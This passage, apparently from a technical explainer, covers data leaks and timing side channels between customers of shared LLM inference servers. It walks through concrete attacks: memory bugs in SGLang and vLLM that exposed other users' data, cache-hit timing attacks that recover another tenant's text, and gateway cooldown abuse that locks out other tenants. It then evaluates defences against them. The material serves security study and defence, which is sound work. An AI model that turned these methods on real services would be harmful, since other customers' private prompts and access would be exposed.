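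Another SGLang user had reported the bug on 6 July, seven weeks before the launch. The user described it as a fault that made the model produce nonsense, and nobody seems to have recognised it as a data leak. A user who gets an irrelevant passage from someone else's data can easily mistake it for something the model made up.

Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic reported the leak to Cloudflare late on 8 September. The next day, Cloudflare reproduced it within 25 minutes of declaring an incident and withdrew the model at 14:00 UTC. It then corrected the configuration, installed a patched engine and restored the model at 19:40. The prefill cache now holds about 2.04 million tokens, almost twice the context window. SGLang rejects overlong prompts before any data moves between machines, and Cloudflare compares the two limits before it deploys a model.

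Cloudflare's public status page that day mentioned only "increased errors", and the full account followed on 26 October. Cornelißen and Digital Matters both point out that the account doesn't say whether Cloudflare informed the affected customers. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the bug on purpose, and the affected requests looked like normal use of long prompts. But a deliberate attack would have been cheap, since a prompt just over the threshold costs about 95 cents at Cloudflare's listed price of $1.40 per million input tokens. The attacker would have received whatever text was left in memory, without being able to choose whose it was.

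If the engine had cleared each page before reusing it, the decode machine would have read zeros. The answers would still have been wrong, but they would have contained nothing from other customers.

Clearing would not prevent a related group of errors that the SGLang team disclosed at the same time. Suppose the clerk cancels a request while a prefill machine is still sending the request's cache. The decode machine frees the pages and gives them to the programmer, and then the last of the clerk's data arrives and overwrites part of the programmer's cache. The team calls this a "distributed use-after-free". According to Cornelißen, it affected default configurations of SGLang with separate prefill and decode from early 2025 until repairs in autumn 2026. To prevent it, the engine has to wait until no more data can arrive before it reuses a page. SGLang can also compare checksums of the cache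 at both ends, but this option is off by default because it takes extra time, and it does not yet work with every model.

Operators still have to make sure that their settings are compatible. Changing the weights, the number format or the way a model is divided among GPUs can change the size of the cache, so Cornelißen advises operators to compare the cache size with the context window each time. SGLang 1.0, released on 4 December 2026, is stricter about configuration in general and rejects some settings that earlier versions ignored or adjusted with only a warning, according to PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026).

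### Two integer overflows in vLLM

Integer overflow caused two flaws in vLLM that became public in the summer of 2026. A whole number stored in 32 bits can reach about 4.3 billion, and counting past that overflows it back to zero.

One of them, CVE-2026-73558, let a request read the numbers of another user in the same batch. It was in a kernel that takes a row of 2d numbers for each token and combines the two halves of the row into d numbers. A separate block of GPU threads handles each token, and it finds the start of its row by a multiplication:

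start of row = block number × 2 × d

Suppose 2d is 32,768. The row for block 131,072 should then start at position 4,294,967,296, but a 32-bit number wraps around to zero at that value, so the block reads the first row of the batch, which may belong to someone else. For other values of d, the wrong position can fall in the middle of a row, so the block reads parts of two rows. OSV's *vLLM* (2026), the entry for this flaw in a public database of software vulnerabilities, states that a request could receive part or all of another user's result.

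In this example, the batch would need over 131,000 tokens, 64 times the default limit of 2,048 on some GPUs. The flaw probably appeared only with unusual settings, and the entry lists an attack as difficult. Clearing old memory would not have helped because the other user's request was still running. vLLM's developers fixed the calculation in version 0.27.0.

The other flaw, PYSEC-2026-3403, did involve leftover data. Some operators download models in GGUF, a compressed format, and vLLM has to expand the weights before using them. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, it reserved a buffer for m × n numbers without clearing it, then passed m × n to the kernel as a 32-bit number. OSV's *vLLM* (2026), the entry for this flaw, gives the example of a matrix with 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns. The total is again 4,294,967,296, which becomes zero in 32 bits, so the kernel would write nothing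 to the buffer. The model would then calculate with whatever the buffer held before, possibly including data from other users' requests, and no error would appear.

To exploit this, an attacker would have to publish a model with an oversized matrix and get a provider to load it. The entry reports no case of this. The leftover data would take the place of weights, so it would be more likely to garble everyone's answers than to appear as readable text, but garbled answers would still violate noninterference. Storing the total in 64 bits fixes the overflow. A fifth function in the same file had a similar overflow but could not leak data this way because it first filled its buffer with zeros.

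### Leftovers on other machines

In the best-known earlier case, LeftoverLocals, one program could read data left behind by another that shared its GPU. Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed it in January 2024. Each multiprocessor on a GPU has a small, fast store called local memory. On some chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, nothing cleared this store between kernels, even when the next kernel belonged to a different program. An attacker could run a short program that reserved local memory, wrote nothing to it and copied out what earlier kernels had left there.

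Sorensen and Khlaaf recovered data left in the local memory of an AMD graphics card while another program answered questions with llama.cpp, an open-source engine popular on personal computers. They recovered about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a kernel, which added up to about 181 megabytes per question with a model of seven billion weights. That was enough to reconstruct the answers with high accuracy. They did not find the flaw on Nvidia's chips, which most large AI services used. The manufacturers of the affected chips could stop the leak by clearing local memory between kernels.

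The same problem can occur with disks. In September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) described a flaw in its Containers service, which runs customers' own programs. The flaw could expose data that earlier customers' programs had left on disk.

A server can also give one client another's data without a memory error. The server included with llama.cpp can save a conversation's KV cache to a named file and load it later, which avoids processing a long text twice. An operator can require clients to present a key, but the server does not record whose key was used to save each file. Any authenticated client who knows or guesses a file's name can therefore restore the state that another client saved. This is harmless on a computer with a single user, but the operator of a shared server has to tie each saved state to an account or turn the feature off.

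### What automated testing has found

Programmers often look for such errors by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Ordinary fuzzers vary one input at a time, but many errors in serving engines appear only when several requests overlap. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces GRIEF, a tool that generates timetables of requests. It changes when requests arrive, cancels some halfway and combines parts of different timetables. For example, it may fill the cache with one set of requests and then send a burst of others just as memory runs out.

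GRIEF tested vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each with a small model. It found 15 potential vulnerabilities, ten of which the engines' developers confirmed. Seven of these, five in vLLM and two in SGLang, were failures to keep requests' data apart, and the developers confirmed all seven. In one case, the model confidently gave a wrong value from another request. The same bug could make the model reason for much longer than usual or get stuck in a loop. No request was malformed, and the attacker needed only an ordinary account.

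GRIEF's method resembles the two-run comparison used to define noninterference. It keeps the text of a prompt fixed, varies the other requests and compares the answers. When two answers differ, GRIEF replays the request under controlled conditions and looks at the first token that changed. If the replay gives the original token nearly the same probability as the new one, GRIEF classifies the difference as harmless. Otherwise, it classifies the difference as a fault.

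This filter removes the rounding effects described in the previous section, which Zhao and colleagues do not treat as bugs. But it could also hide a real leak that changes a token only where two candidates are close. Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition, so on a server that otherwise reproduces its answers exactly, any remaining difference would be a fault. The filter would then be unnecessary, and errors in memory handling would be easier to catch.

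Sixteen hours of fuzzing found seven isolation failures in two of the most widely used engines, so there are probably more. Fuzzing cannot show how many remain. It would have had little chance of finding the Cloudflare bug unless someone had set up the test with separate prefill and decode machines, mismatched limits and prompts of 700,000 tokens. Ruling out such errors would require a proof that covers the engine's code.

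### Errors and design

In almost all these cases, the engine or the chip did something its developers had not intended, such as SGLang continuing with a rejected request or vLLM reading another user's row. The repairs consist of a corrected check, a larger number type or a record of who owns a file. These changes are minor, and tenants can go on sharing batches and memory as before.

By contrast, the programmer's delay behind the clerk's letter occurs when the engine works exactly as its developers intended. So do the changes in rounding and the faster answer a customer gets when someone else's text is already in the cache. A patch can remove these effects only by changing how tenants share the machine, which reduces speed or capacity.

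Noninterference rules out accidental leaks too, so a service with an undiscovered bug of this kind fails the standard however well its design separates tenants. GPU code changes quickly, and new versions can introduce new errors. Leaving memory uncleared is a design decision that leaks nothing on its own, but it means the next wrong count can put another user's data, such as a patient's letter, into an answer instead of only making the answer wrong.

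## Can one user's request change when another's answer arrives?

A server with batch-invariant kernels and no memory bugs could give the programmer the same words whatever the clerk does, but the clerk could still change when those words arrive. The clerk's requests slow the programmer's answer by taking up part of the machine, and can speed it up by leaving text in the cache.

### Sharing a batch and a queue

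In August 2026, Chang and colleagues measured the slowdown. They sent a server one request with a 10,000-token context and recorded how long each new token took. Then they added one or two other requests, each with a 128,000-token context.

| Long requests in the same batch | Time per token for the short request | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.01 ms | – |
| One | 11.08 ms | 38.3% |
| Two | 14.39 ms | 79.7% |

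The short request required the same computation in all three cases. But the requests in a batch advance together, and no step can end until the GPU has read the keys and values of every text in the batch. Each long document added slightly more than 3 milliseconds per token, so a tenant who knew the model's usual speed could estimate how many such documents other tenants were processing. Two such documents make a 1,000-token answer finish more than six seconds later.

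Requests can also delay each other before they reach the model. Chang and colleagues tested this on an embedding service, a program that turns texts into lists of numbers for searching. A short query took 5.6 milliseconds on average when the service was otherwise idle. It took 40 milliseconds with documents arriving in the background at 106,000 tokens per second, and 200 milliseconds at 128,000 tokens per second. A fifth more traffic made the query take five times as long, which is typical of a queue close to its capacity.

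### Why a scheduler that never idles reveals load

The mainstream engines all have work-conserving schedulers, which never leave the machine idle while any request is waiting. Such a scheduler can't hide every tenant's load from every other tenant if it delivers results as soon as they are ready. Suppose the clerk and the programmer send jobs at the same moment, and each job needs the whole machine for one second. Either job alone would finish after one second. Together they take two, so at least one finishes late, and the tenant who sent it can tell that somebody else is using the machine. If the programmer's job has priority, the programmer won't notice the clerk, but the clerk's job will still be late. Hiding both tenants requires making each wait two seconds even when the other is away.

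*Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers* (Gong and Kiyavash, 2014) considers a machine shared by an ordinary user and an attacker, and proves a minimum leakage for every work-conserving scheduler that makes no random choices. Serving jobs in order of arrival, as AI engines do by default, reveals the user's arrival times completely when the user sends jobs very rarely, so a clerk who sends only an occasional letter is among the most exposed.

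The best scheduler of this kind is a variant of time division. *Mitigating Timing Side Channel in Shared Schedulers* (2013) describes ordinary time division, in which each user has fixed time slots when the processor serves nobody else. The work-conserving variant lets other users use the empty slots. Gong and Kiyavash found that this variant only halves the leakage from rare jobs.

Holding jobs back protects privacy better. *An Information Theoretic Study of Timing Side Channels in Two-user Schedulers* (Gong, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam, 2013) analyses a scheduler that collects both users' jobs for a while and then serves them as a group. Longer delays give more privacy, and the most private version needs long ones. The amounts of leakage in such models do not apply to an AI service, because a GPU can process many requests at once, but the argument about the two jobs still applies whenever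 two requests take longer together than one does alone.

### Gateways that remember failures

Influence can also last longer than the request that caused it. Many organisations reach AI models through a gateway, a program that takes requests from many tenants and forwards each request to one of several running copies of a model, called deployments. The University of Minnesota, for example, uses the LiteLLM gateway. When a deployment returns an error, LiteLLM stops using it for a cooldown period, five seconds by default. All tenants share the cooldown record, so they don't each have to discover the same broken server.

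In *Cooldown Landmines*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed that such a record can shut tenants out of a working deployment. When one tenant uses up a deployment's quota, the deployment returns a rate-limit error and the gateway excludes it for every tenant until a cooldown ends, even if the quota recovers sooner. In one test with a 15-second cooldown, LiteLLM turned a second tenant away three, six and nine seconds after the first had stopped, although requests sent directly to the model succeeded each time. LiteLLM could also record a deployment as failing because of requests that the gateway itself had rejected under the sender's own limit and never passed on.

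The excluded tenant may get no answer, or an answer from a fallback model, possibly one running in a region the tenant's own rules forbid. Exclusion can also change group decisions. In an experiment where five voters chose answers to multiple-choice questions, one voter reversed all eight decisions that had gone against it by blocking the other four from their model.

Gao and colleagues' main repair keeps a separate record of rate-limit errors for each tenant and shares only the records of other faults. Over five pairs of runs, the number of requests diverted after the deployments had recovered fell from 54 of 60 to none. The repair also sends more traffic to overloaded deployments, because each tenant has to find out separately that the quota is used up. With 64 tenants, the median number of requests sent to the deployments rose from 15 to 209. The quota is still shared, so while one tenant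 is using it heavily, another can still get errors.

### What a fast answer reveals

The KV cache creates a more specific leak because it can reveal what another tenant wrote. vLLM identifies each block by a key computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's key, so a new request can reuse stored blocks up to the first one that differs and skip their prefill. This is called a cache hit, or a cross-tenant hit if another tenant's text created the blocks.

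Suppose the clinic's letters all open with the same form, followed by a name and a diagnosis. A stranger who knows the form can send it with a guessed name and diagnosis. If the guess is right, the answer starts sooner, which shows that someone has sent the same text since the provider last cleared it. Providers say they keep such text for five minutes to 24 hours.

Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the gap grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model. It was negligible for a model with half a billion weights. Heavy traffic also hid the gap, because waiting times then varied by more than the time the cache saved.

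*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the first attacks. Early Bird, from 2024, succeeded 89% of the time on average and needed about 113 requests for each token it recovered. The attack by Wu and colleagues, presented in 2025, used the order in which answers came back. It succeeded 95 to 99% of the time, with 148 to 306 requests per token. According to *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), an audit then found caches shared between users on seven of 17 commercial services, and providers restricted sharing to a single account.

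### Why everyone behind a hit moves up

Early attacks and defences concentrated on the request that contains the guess, but in *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao examined what happens to the time that a cache hit saves. For example, a test request might be at the front of a queue, with three unrelated requests, A, B and C, behind it. The test request takes 100 milliseconds if the engine has to process all of it, but only 30 if its opening is in the cache. The others take 50 milliseconds each.

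| | Test request | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes without a hit | 100 ms | 150 ms | 200 ms | 250 ms |
| Finishes with a hit | 30 ms | 80 ms | 130 ms | 180 ms |
| Time gained | 70 ms | 70 ms | 70 ms | 70 ms |

Each waiting request finishes the full 70 milliseconds earlier, because the engine starts each request as soon as it finishes the one before. This continues until the queue is empty. Someone timing A, B and C can therefore detect the hit, even though none of these requests contains the guessed text.

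On an otherwise idle vLLM server with one Nvidia L40S GPU and the model Llama 3.1 8B, a cache hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. SGLang showed the same pattern. When 16 answers were already in their decode phase, their next six tokens also came 8 to 279 milliseconds sooner, depending on the length of the hit.

Dividing work into steps can enlarge a small saving. If a request fits into a step only when 16 tokens are cached, its answer comes a whole step later when they are not. Sun and Xiao set up a queue of requests this way, and a 16-token cache hit on the test request made seven of the eight requests behind it finish 156 to 162 milliseconds earlier. The test request's own timing barely changed. An observer's advantage was 0.07 using only that timing and 0.987 using the timing of the requests behind it.

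### How well it works on a busy server

Other customers' requests disturb the queue, so Sun and Xiao repeated the experiment while replaying a public record of traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud. With the server at up to half of its capacity, a single test showed whether a text of 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens was in the cache, with an advantage of at least 0.98. These figures come from their second and third runs, because a design flaw in the first left the advantage for 256-token texts at 0.50 to 0.94. They corrected the flaw before the second run and froze every setting for the third.

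The test request's own timing gave little information under the same traffic. For texts of 1,024 tokens, its advantage was between −0.03 and 0.19 at a quarter and half of capacity, because ordinary variation in waiting times was much larger than the time saved.

Several things weaken the method. At three quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, mainly because the engine had already discarded the text to make room. At 90% and above, the test requests and the other traffic together overloaded the server. Spreading the traffic over several servers also helps, as the results at a quarter and half of capacity show:

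| Setting | 1,024-token text | 4,096-token text |
|---|---|---|
| One server | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 |
| Two servers, requests follow the cached text | 0.87–0.88 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Four servers, requests follow the cached text | 0.60–0.71 | 0.90–0.98 |

If the router ignores the cache and sends requests to four servers in turn, one test of a 1,024-token text scores only 0.02 to 0.11. But honest users' requests then miss the cached text just as often, so the provider loses much of the benefit of sharing.

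Short texts are harder to detect on a busy server, and the length needed for detection rises with the number of tokens the engine processes per step. On a GPU where vLLM's default is 8,192 tokens per step instead of 2,048, the method detected 1,024-token texts with an advantage of at most 0.45. Someone else's request can also disrupt a measurement if it arrives at the wrong moment.

A hit shows only that somebody used a certain text, so the observer needs a good list of guesses. With the server at up to half of capacity, the method wrongly reported a text as cached in one of 782 trials. The statistical upper limit for that error rate is 0.61%. If the rate were that high and only one candidate in 1,000 were cached, a positive result would be right only 14% of the time. The method works much better with few candidates. In one test, a user asked questions of a system that looks up passages from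 Wikipedia, and the observer had to say which of four passages the system had retrieved. The observer was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half of capacity, compared with 25% for guessing. To do this, the observer had to know when the user asked.

### Can customers see each other on commercial services?

Those experiments used at most four servers. For *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao tested the public services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In each trial they sent a request chosen at random to be either very long or only 64 tokens. They measured how long other short requests, sent around the same time, waited for their first token, and tried to tell from those waits which kind of request they had sent.

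| Service and model | Advantage from the request itself | Advantage from a request sent just after it | Upper limit for the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.997 | −0.004 | 0.019 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.793 | −0.010 | 0.037 |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.992 | −0.010 | 0.035 |

The long request's own delay was obvious, but neighbouring requests showed no sign of delay. This is probably because these companies run so many servers that two requests seldom share a queue. A cache hit changes the load by less than a long request does, so its effect on neighbouring requests should be even harder to detect.

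This is good evidence that a casual observer learns little, but the isolation it shows is statistical. An advantage of 0.037 is close to the 0.04 in the first line of the earlier table of bell curves, which rose to 0.89 after 1,000 independent observations. The test also measured the wait for the first token, while the slowdown that Chang and colleagues found affects later tokens. It also provides little evidence about a company that runs vLLM on a few GPUs of its own.

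### Separate caches for each tenant

Salting is the simplest defence against the cache leak. The engine adds a secret value for each tenant when it computes the cache keys. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) places this salt at the start of the chain of keys. Each block's key depends on the one before, so the salt affects every key in the chain. Identical texts from two tenants therefore never match, and the two caches are completely separate. vLLM accepts a salt with each request.

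Salting does not prevent contention, so the clerk's long letter still delays the programmer's question. The letter can also push the programmer's earlier text out of the shared memory pool, which slows a later request that should have been fast.

The protection also separates only the parties the provider can tell apart, which are usually accounts. Resellers and applications often serve many people through one account, and those people still share a cache. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend that whoever can tell these customers apart, such as the reseller, should pass the engine a separate key for each one.

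The slowdown from separating caches depends on how much text the tenants have in common. In three public collections of conversations and prompts, Chu and colleagues found that 9%, 25% and 63% of the cached material could be reused across users. Giving each user a separate cache made the wait for the first token 2 to 9% longer with Llama 2 13B, and 8 to 39% longer with the 70B version. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports a wait about 45% longer for a model with 14 billion weights at moderate load, and several times the original wait for smaller models as load rises. Separating caches by account causes less slowdown, because an application's users can still share its standard instructions. In Sun and Xiao's tests for *Isonomy*, separation by account kept 94.5% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing.

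### Sharing only what seems harmless

Other defences try to keep some of the reuse. SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, shares a block between users only after checking that it contains nothing sensitive. Every new block starts as private. Fixed patterns catch items such as phone numbers, a small language model looks for less obvious personal details, and the main model decides the cases still in doubt, which make up fewer than 8% of requests. The checks run in the background, so a slow check delays sharing but not the answer.

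SafeKV processed up to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as a system with separate caches. In conversations with DeepSeek R1, separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 118%, while SafeKV lengthened it by 34%. In more than 94% of the time windows that Chu and colleagues tested, an attacker could not reliably distinguish cache hits from misses on sensitive text.

The remaining windows matter because one leaked diagnosis may be all an attacker wants. SafeKV also monitors for suspicious reuse and makes affected blocks private again, but the paper describes the trigger in two opposite ways. In the design, SafeKV responds when unusually many different users hit a block, while in the security analysis it responds when few users hit a block very often. An attacker could avoid the second trigger by using more accounts.

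Sun and Xiao also object to the principle, because text that SafeKV classifies as harmless stays readable and can still reveal something private. A public leaflet about a disease contains no personal data, but a cache hit on it shows that somebody has just asked a question that led the system to retrieve it.

CacheSolidarity records which user created each block and flags the block when a second user reuses it, whatever the block contains. After that, a user's request can reuse text up to the flag, but can reuse text beyond it only if that user created it. An attacker who guesses at diagnoses sets the flag with the first wrong guess, because the guess reuses the clinic's form. The system then has to compute the text after the form in each later guess, whether the guess is right or wrong.

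Pennas and colleagues tested this with 20 guesses, the ninth of them correct. The ninth answer was visibly faster on an unprotected server, but looked like the rest with CacheSolidarity. The system allowed up to 70% more reuse than separate caches and cut latency by up to 30%. Pennas and colleagues say it does not protect a secret whose opening has not yet been flagged if the attacker's first guess is right. They argue that covering that case would mean giving every user a separate cache.

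Sun and Xiao's method needs only one guess, so it falls within this exception. It detected the first cross-tenant hit with an advantage of about 0.98. The flags also created a new leak, because a flag's position depends on what another user sent. After repairing a defect in the public code, Sun and Xiao could read the flags with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

Pennas and colleagues also let operators switch the protection off while hits and misses take similar times, as they do under heavy load. That comparison covers only the requests that have the hits. At half of capacity, Sun and Xiao found little timing difference in those requests but a clear one in the requests queued behind them, so the protection could be switched off while the queue was still leaking. Sun and Xiao did not test the switch because the public code does not include it.

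### Disguising the hit

A provider could let all tenants share the cache and delay each answer that benefits from another tenant's text until it takes as long as a cache miss. The tenant gets no faster answer, but the provider still saves GPU time. *Mirage* applies this delay only when someone seems to be guessing another tenant's text. It counts the different continuations that follow a sensitive opening, and once they exceed a limit, it delays the whole stream of tokens to match a typical miss. Yan and Zhang report that this reduced the success of three known attacks almost to chance, with up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches. By design, it does not delay the answers to the first few guesses.

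Sun and Xiao evaluated an ideal version of the disguise, in which the delayed request looks exactly like a miss. The requests behind it still revealed the hit, with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang, because the GPU started on them sooner. They did not test *Mirage*, but it should have the same weakness, since its GPU also keeps serving other requests at full speed.

A few weeks later, Sun and Xiao built such a disguise, called Isonomy. This doesn't contradict their earlier work, because Isonomy is meant for services that pass their test on neighbouring requests, as the three commercial ones did. If tenants can't see each other's load, only the request with the cache hit needs hiding. The gateway works out which server would have handled that request without the hit, then holds the answer until that server would have had it ready. It either predicts that time, with some randomness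 added, or runs a stand-in for the skipped work and lets waiting requests use the space.

With eight servers, the estimated advantage in detecting hits from timing was at most 0.07, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. The version that predicts the time kept 98.4% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing, more than separation by account did. It added at most a quarter of a second to the 90th-percentile wait for the first token. For a provider who accepts statistical isolation, this is the best combination of the defences here. Noninterference would require an advantage of exactly zero and no visible load, which is far more expensive.

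### Random delays

A provider can also add a random delay to every answer. *Governing the KV Cache* reports that random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds stopped a simulated version of Wu and colleagues' attack, in which a cache hit took 5 milliseconds and a miss took 50. Under the same noise, Sun and Xiao could still detect hits with an advantage above 0.98 on a server running at up to half its capacity.

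The noise fails because a hit shifts all the requests behind it by the same amount, while their random delays differ. Averaging 16 requests reduces noise of 20 milliseconds to 5, well below the 68-millisecond shift from a 1,024-token hit. Longer delays can work, but to bring the advantage down to 0.1 on an idle server, they had to average 9 to 16 times the shift. Hiding a 1,024-token hit, which saves less than a tenth of a second, therefore means adding roughly 0.6 to 1.1 seconds to every answer, even for customers who never reuse anything.

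## What would it cost to hide other users' activity completely?

The defences in the previous section leave the programmer some chance, often small, of noticing what the clerk did. For the KV cache, removing that chance completely is possible in theory. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao worked out what this would take and proved that tenants would then gain nothing from sharing the cache.

### Any benefit a tenant can see is also a signal

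Their definition of security, introduced earlier, compares the real traffic, W, with a version Wᵃ in which fresh random tokens replace every text that account a has in common with other accounts. A service is secure up to ε if

TV(view of O in W, view of O in Wᵃ) ≤ ε

for every W, every account a and every group O of other accounts within a rate budget. The provider may use any method to meet the condition, even one that involves reading all the texts and checking who sent them.

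Suppose five clinics have sent the same public leaflet, and the programmer now sends it too. A cache hit would make the programmer's answer faster, but the permitted leakage limits how much the programmer can gain. If we replace the leaflet in the first clinic's requests with random tokens, the programmer's view changes by at most ε, because the programmer counts as an observer. Replacing it in the second clinic's requests changes the view by at most another ε, and so on. After five replacements, nobody else has sent the leaflet, so it cannot cause a hit, yet the programmer's view has changed by at most 5ε.

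In general, let k be the number of other accounts that sent the text, and let R be the gap between the best and worst possible values of whatever the programmer cares about, such as waiting time. Then

average gain from the shared text ≤ R × k × ε.

If the answer takes 30 milliseconds with a hit and 100 without, and nothing else affects the time, then R is 70 milliseconds. With five clinics and ε = 0.01, the programmer can gain at most 3.5 milliseconds on average. Gaining the full 70 milliseconds would require an ε of at least 0.2.

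The limit is much looser in other conditions. If waiting times can range up to ten seconds, the same ε permits an average gain of half a second, which is more than most hits save. The limit also hardly restricts sharing a text that hundreds of accounts use, because adding or removing one account makes little difference. A provider might therefore share a text only after a secret, random number of accounts have sent it, but Sun and Xiao point out that an attacker can pass any threshold by sending the text from enough accounts of its own. If the attacker also knows when the victim sends a request, it can then detect the victim's own hit from the requests queued behind it.

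When ε is zero, the gain is zero for every k and R. Only the provider can then benefit from the skipped work, by using the idle GPU time to save energy or run its own jobs. The provider could still pass on some of this benefit through lower prices if it fixes them in advance, because prices that don't depend on current traffic are the same in W and Wᵃ. The theorem covers only tenants within the rate budget. Whether a provider could let larger customers benefit while hiding the hits from everyone else is an open question.

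### The lockstep replica

Sun and Xiao also describe a way to reach zero leakage. Alongside the real engine, the provider runs a replica of the scheduler, which works out a timetable without running the model. The service then works as follows:

1. The replica receives the same requests as the engine but treats every cross-tenant hit as a miss. It uses the requests' lengths, settings and arrival times, and each account's hits on its own earlier text.
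2. It gives each step a fixed duration, which depends only on the step's shape: how many requests and tokens it contains and how long their texts are.
3. The engine runs the same batch as the replica but skips any tokens it can take from another account's cache.
4. If the engine finishes early, it waits until the replica's step ends.
5. The engine keeps every cache block that the replica's timetable assumes it has.
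6. The service releases all answers, error messages, usage figures and bills at the replica's times.

Under lockstep, the four requests in the earlier queue example always finish when they would without a hit, so no tenant can tell whether a hit occurred. A hit leaves the GPU idle for 70 milliseconds.

Sun and Xiao have proved the result only for a single server. The proof also requires that every real step finish within the time the replica allows and that the service release each result exactly on time. Each answer must depend only on its own request and seed, which requires batch-invariant kernels. The victim's behaviour must not reveal the text in other ways, such as through the length of the answers. The theorems also exclude mixture-of-experts models, whose step times depend on what the texts contain.

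Exact timing is the hardest of these to achieve. Sun and Xiao tested timed steps by running the matrix multiplications of Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU. An observer's advantage in detecting skipped work was 0.98 with no safety margin in the deadlines and 0.55 with a 2% margin. Skipping work left the GPU idle, and it ran faster afterward, so later steps missed their deadlines less often. A 5% margin hid the skipped work and made each step 2.3% longer than steps run back to back.

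In a repetition of the test, no step missed its deadline, but the observer still had an advantage of 0.19 to 0.57 at margins of 3%, 5% and 7%, though none at 4%. The timer that released the results ran late, and how late depended on how long the GPU had been idle. The difference averaged about 10 microseconds. Client programs on another machine saw the responses from a single step spread over about 100 microseconds. A real observer would therefore probably need many measurements to notice the difference, but it would still violate a standard of exactly zero leakage.

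### What padding costs

The timetable needs margins because the provider knows only roughly how long skipped work would have taken. Suppose it knows that a step takes between 155.5 and 156.5 milliseconds. If a hit skips the step, nobody learns its true duration, so the service can't use that duration to decide when to release the results. To hide whether there was a hit, the service must release the results at the same time when it does run the step, so it must always allow at least 156.5 milliseconds for it.

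Sun and Xiao prove a version of this argument for services that only pause or hold back results, on a server with a constant supply of prompts. If the steps are as fast as the provider's estimates allow, every answer arrives later on average than it would without sharing. The delay is at least the total uncertainty in the durations of all earlier steps in the same busy period that had a new shape and contained a potential hit. A potential hit is a passage that another account could have put in the cache, whether or not any account did. Only steps with new shapes count because the provider can learn the duration of a shape it has already run.

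A hit saves time once, while the padding keeps growing. On Sun and Xiao's GPU, a hit of 1,024 tokens saves 68 milliseconds. If every step adds padding of 0.13% of its length, which matches their most precise table of durations, the padding uses up those 68 milliseconds after

68 ms ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 50 seconds.

With a rougher formula that is off by 16%, this takes 0.4 seconds. For a hit of 4,096 tokens, which saves about 300 milliseconds, the corresponding times are 230 seconds and 2 seconds.

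Even padding of 0.13% reduces how many requests the server can handle, and the provider gets only idle time in return. Separate caches for each tenant need no padding and give tenants slightly faster answers. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend separate caches, and suggest lockstep only for providers who care more about energy than capacity.

The theorem doesn't apply if the service replaces the skipped work with other work of exactly the same shape. Isonomy's mode with stand-ins tries to do this with waiting requests, but Sun and Xiao found that suitable requests were often missing. When they isolated every request from every other, 39% of the tokens the GPUs computed in one workload were dummies. Across three workloads, throughput was only 7 to 26% higher than with no reuse.

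### What this definition leaves visible

Sun and Xiao's definition does not require the service to hide the length of the clerk's letter. The replica's timetable depends on that length, so a long letter can delay the programmer's question even with perfect lockstep. The 1982 standard forbids this delay, and also requires the service to hide when the letter arrived and whether the clerk sent anything.

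In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao define the load visibility of a request as the total variation distance between what other requests reveal when it is present and when it is absent. They prove that an observer who watches only those other requests can distinguish a hit from a miss with an advantage no greater than the sum of the load visibilities in the two cases. Hiding the load therefore also hides the hits from that observer, but the converse does not hold. Noninterference requires a load visibility of zero for every request the clerk might send.

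To hide other users' activity completely, the provider must return the programmer's answers at times that depend only on the programmer's own requests and on chance. If every tenant is to have this protection, the provider cannot adjust the schedule to demand. Each tenant then has to wait just as long when the others are idle, as with the two one-second jobs in the previous section. The provider can use idle tenants' time only for work that no tenant observes, and this work must never delay a tenant's next request.

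### Fixed time slots

Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* applies such a schedule to a computer whose processors share a bus, the connection to memory. A malicious program can send a 1 by flooding the bus for a millisecond and a 0 by not using it. A second program can read more than 1,000 bits per second this way by timing its own memory requests. Giving each of n processors a fixed slot in turn reduces the channel's capacity to zero, but no processor then gets more than 1/n of the bus, and slots go unused while other processors wait.

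Suppose ten tenants share a GPU in this way. Each gets a tenth of the time slots and on average needs only a fifth of its share. The GPU is then busy 20% of the time (10 × 1/10 × 1/5) and idle the other 80%. A tenant with a sudden burst of work still has to wait for its own slots, even if the other nine are using none of theirs.

Besides sometimes sitting idle, time slots prevent tenants from sharing weight reads. In the earlier example of a model with 140 gigabytes of weights, a GPU took 7 milliseconds to produce one token for a single request. With ten slots of that length, each tenant gets one token every 70 milliseconds, so a 500-token answer takes 35 seconds instead of 3.5.

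Gray also proposed a compromise in which the system chooses at random, every 10 milliseconds, whether the processors use fixed slots or compete for the bus. In Gray's model, the channel carries a little under 700 bits per second if they always compete, and its capacity falls almost in proportion as they compete less often. The speed available to a single processor also falls in proportion. A provider could choose any mix of the two, but the leak disappears only if the slots are always fixed.

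### Fixed places in a batch

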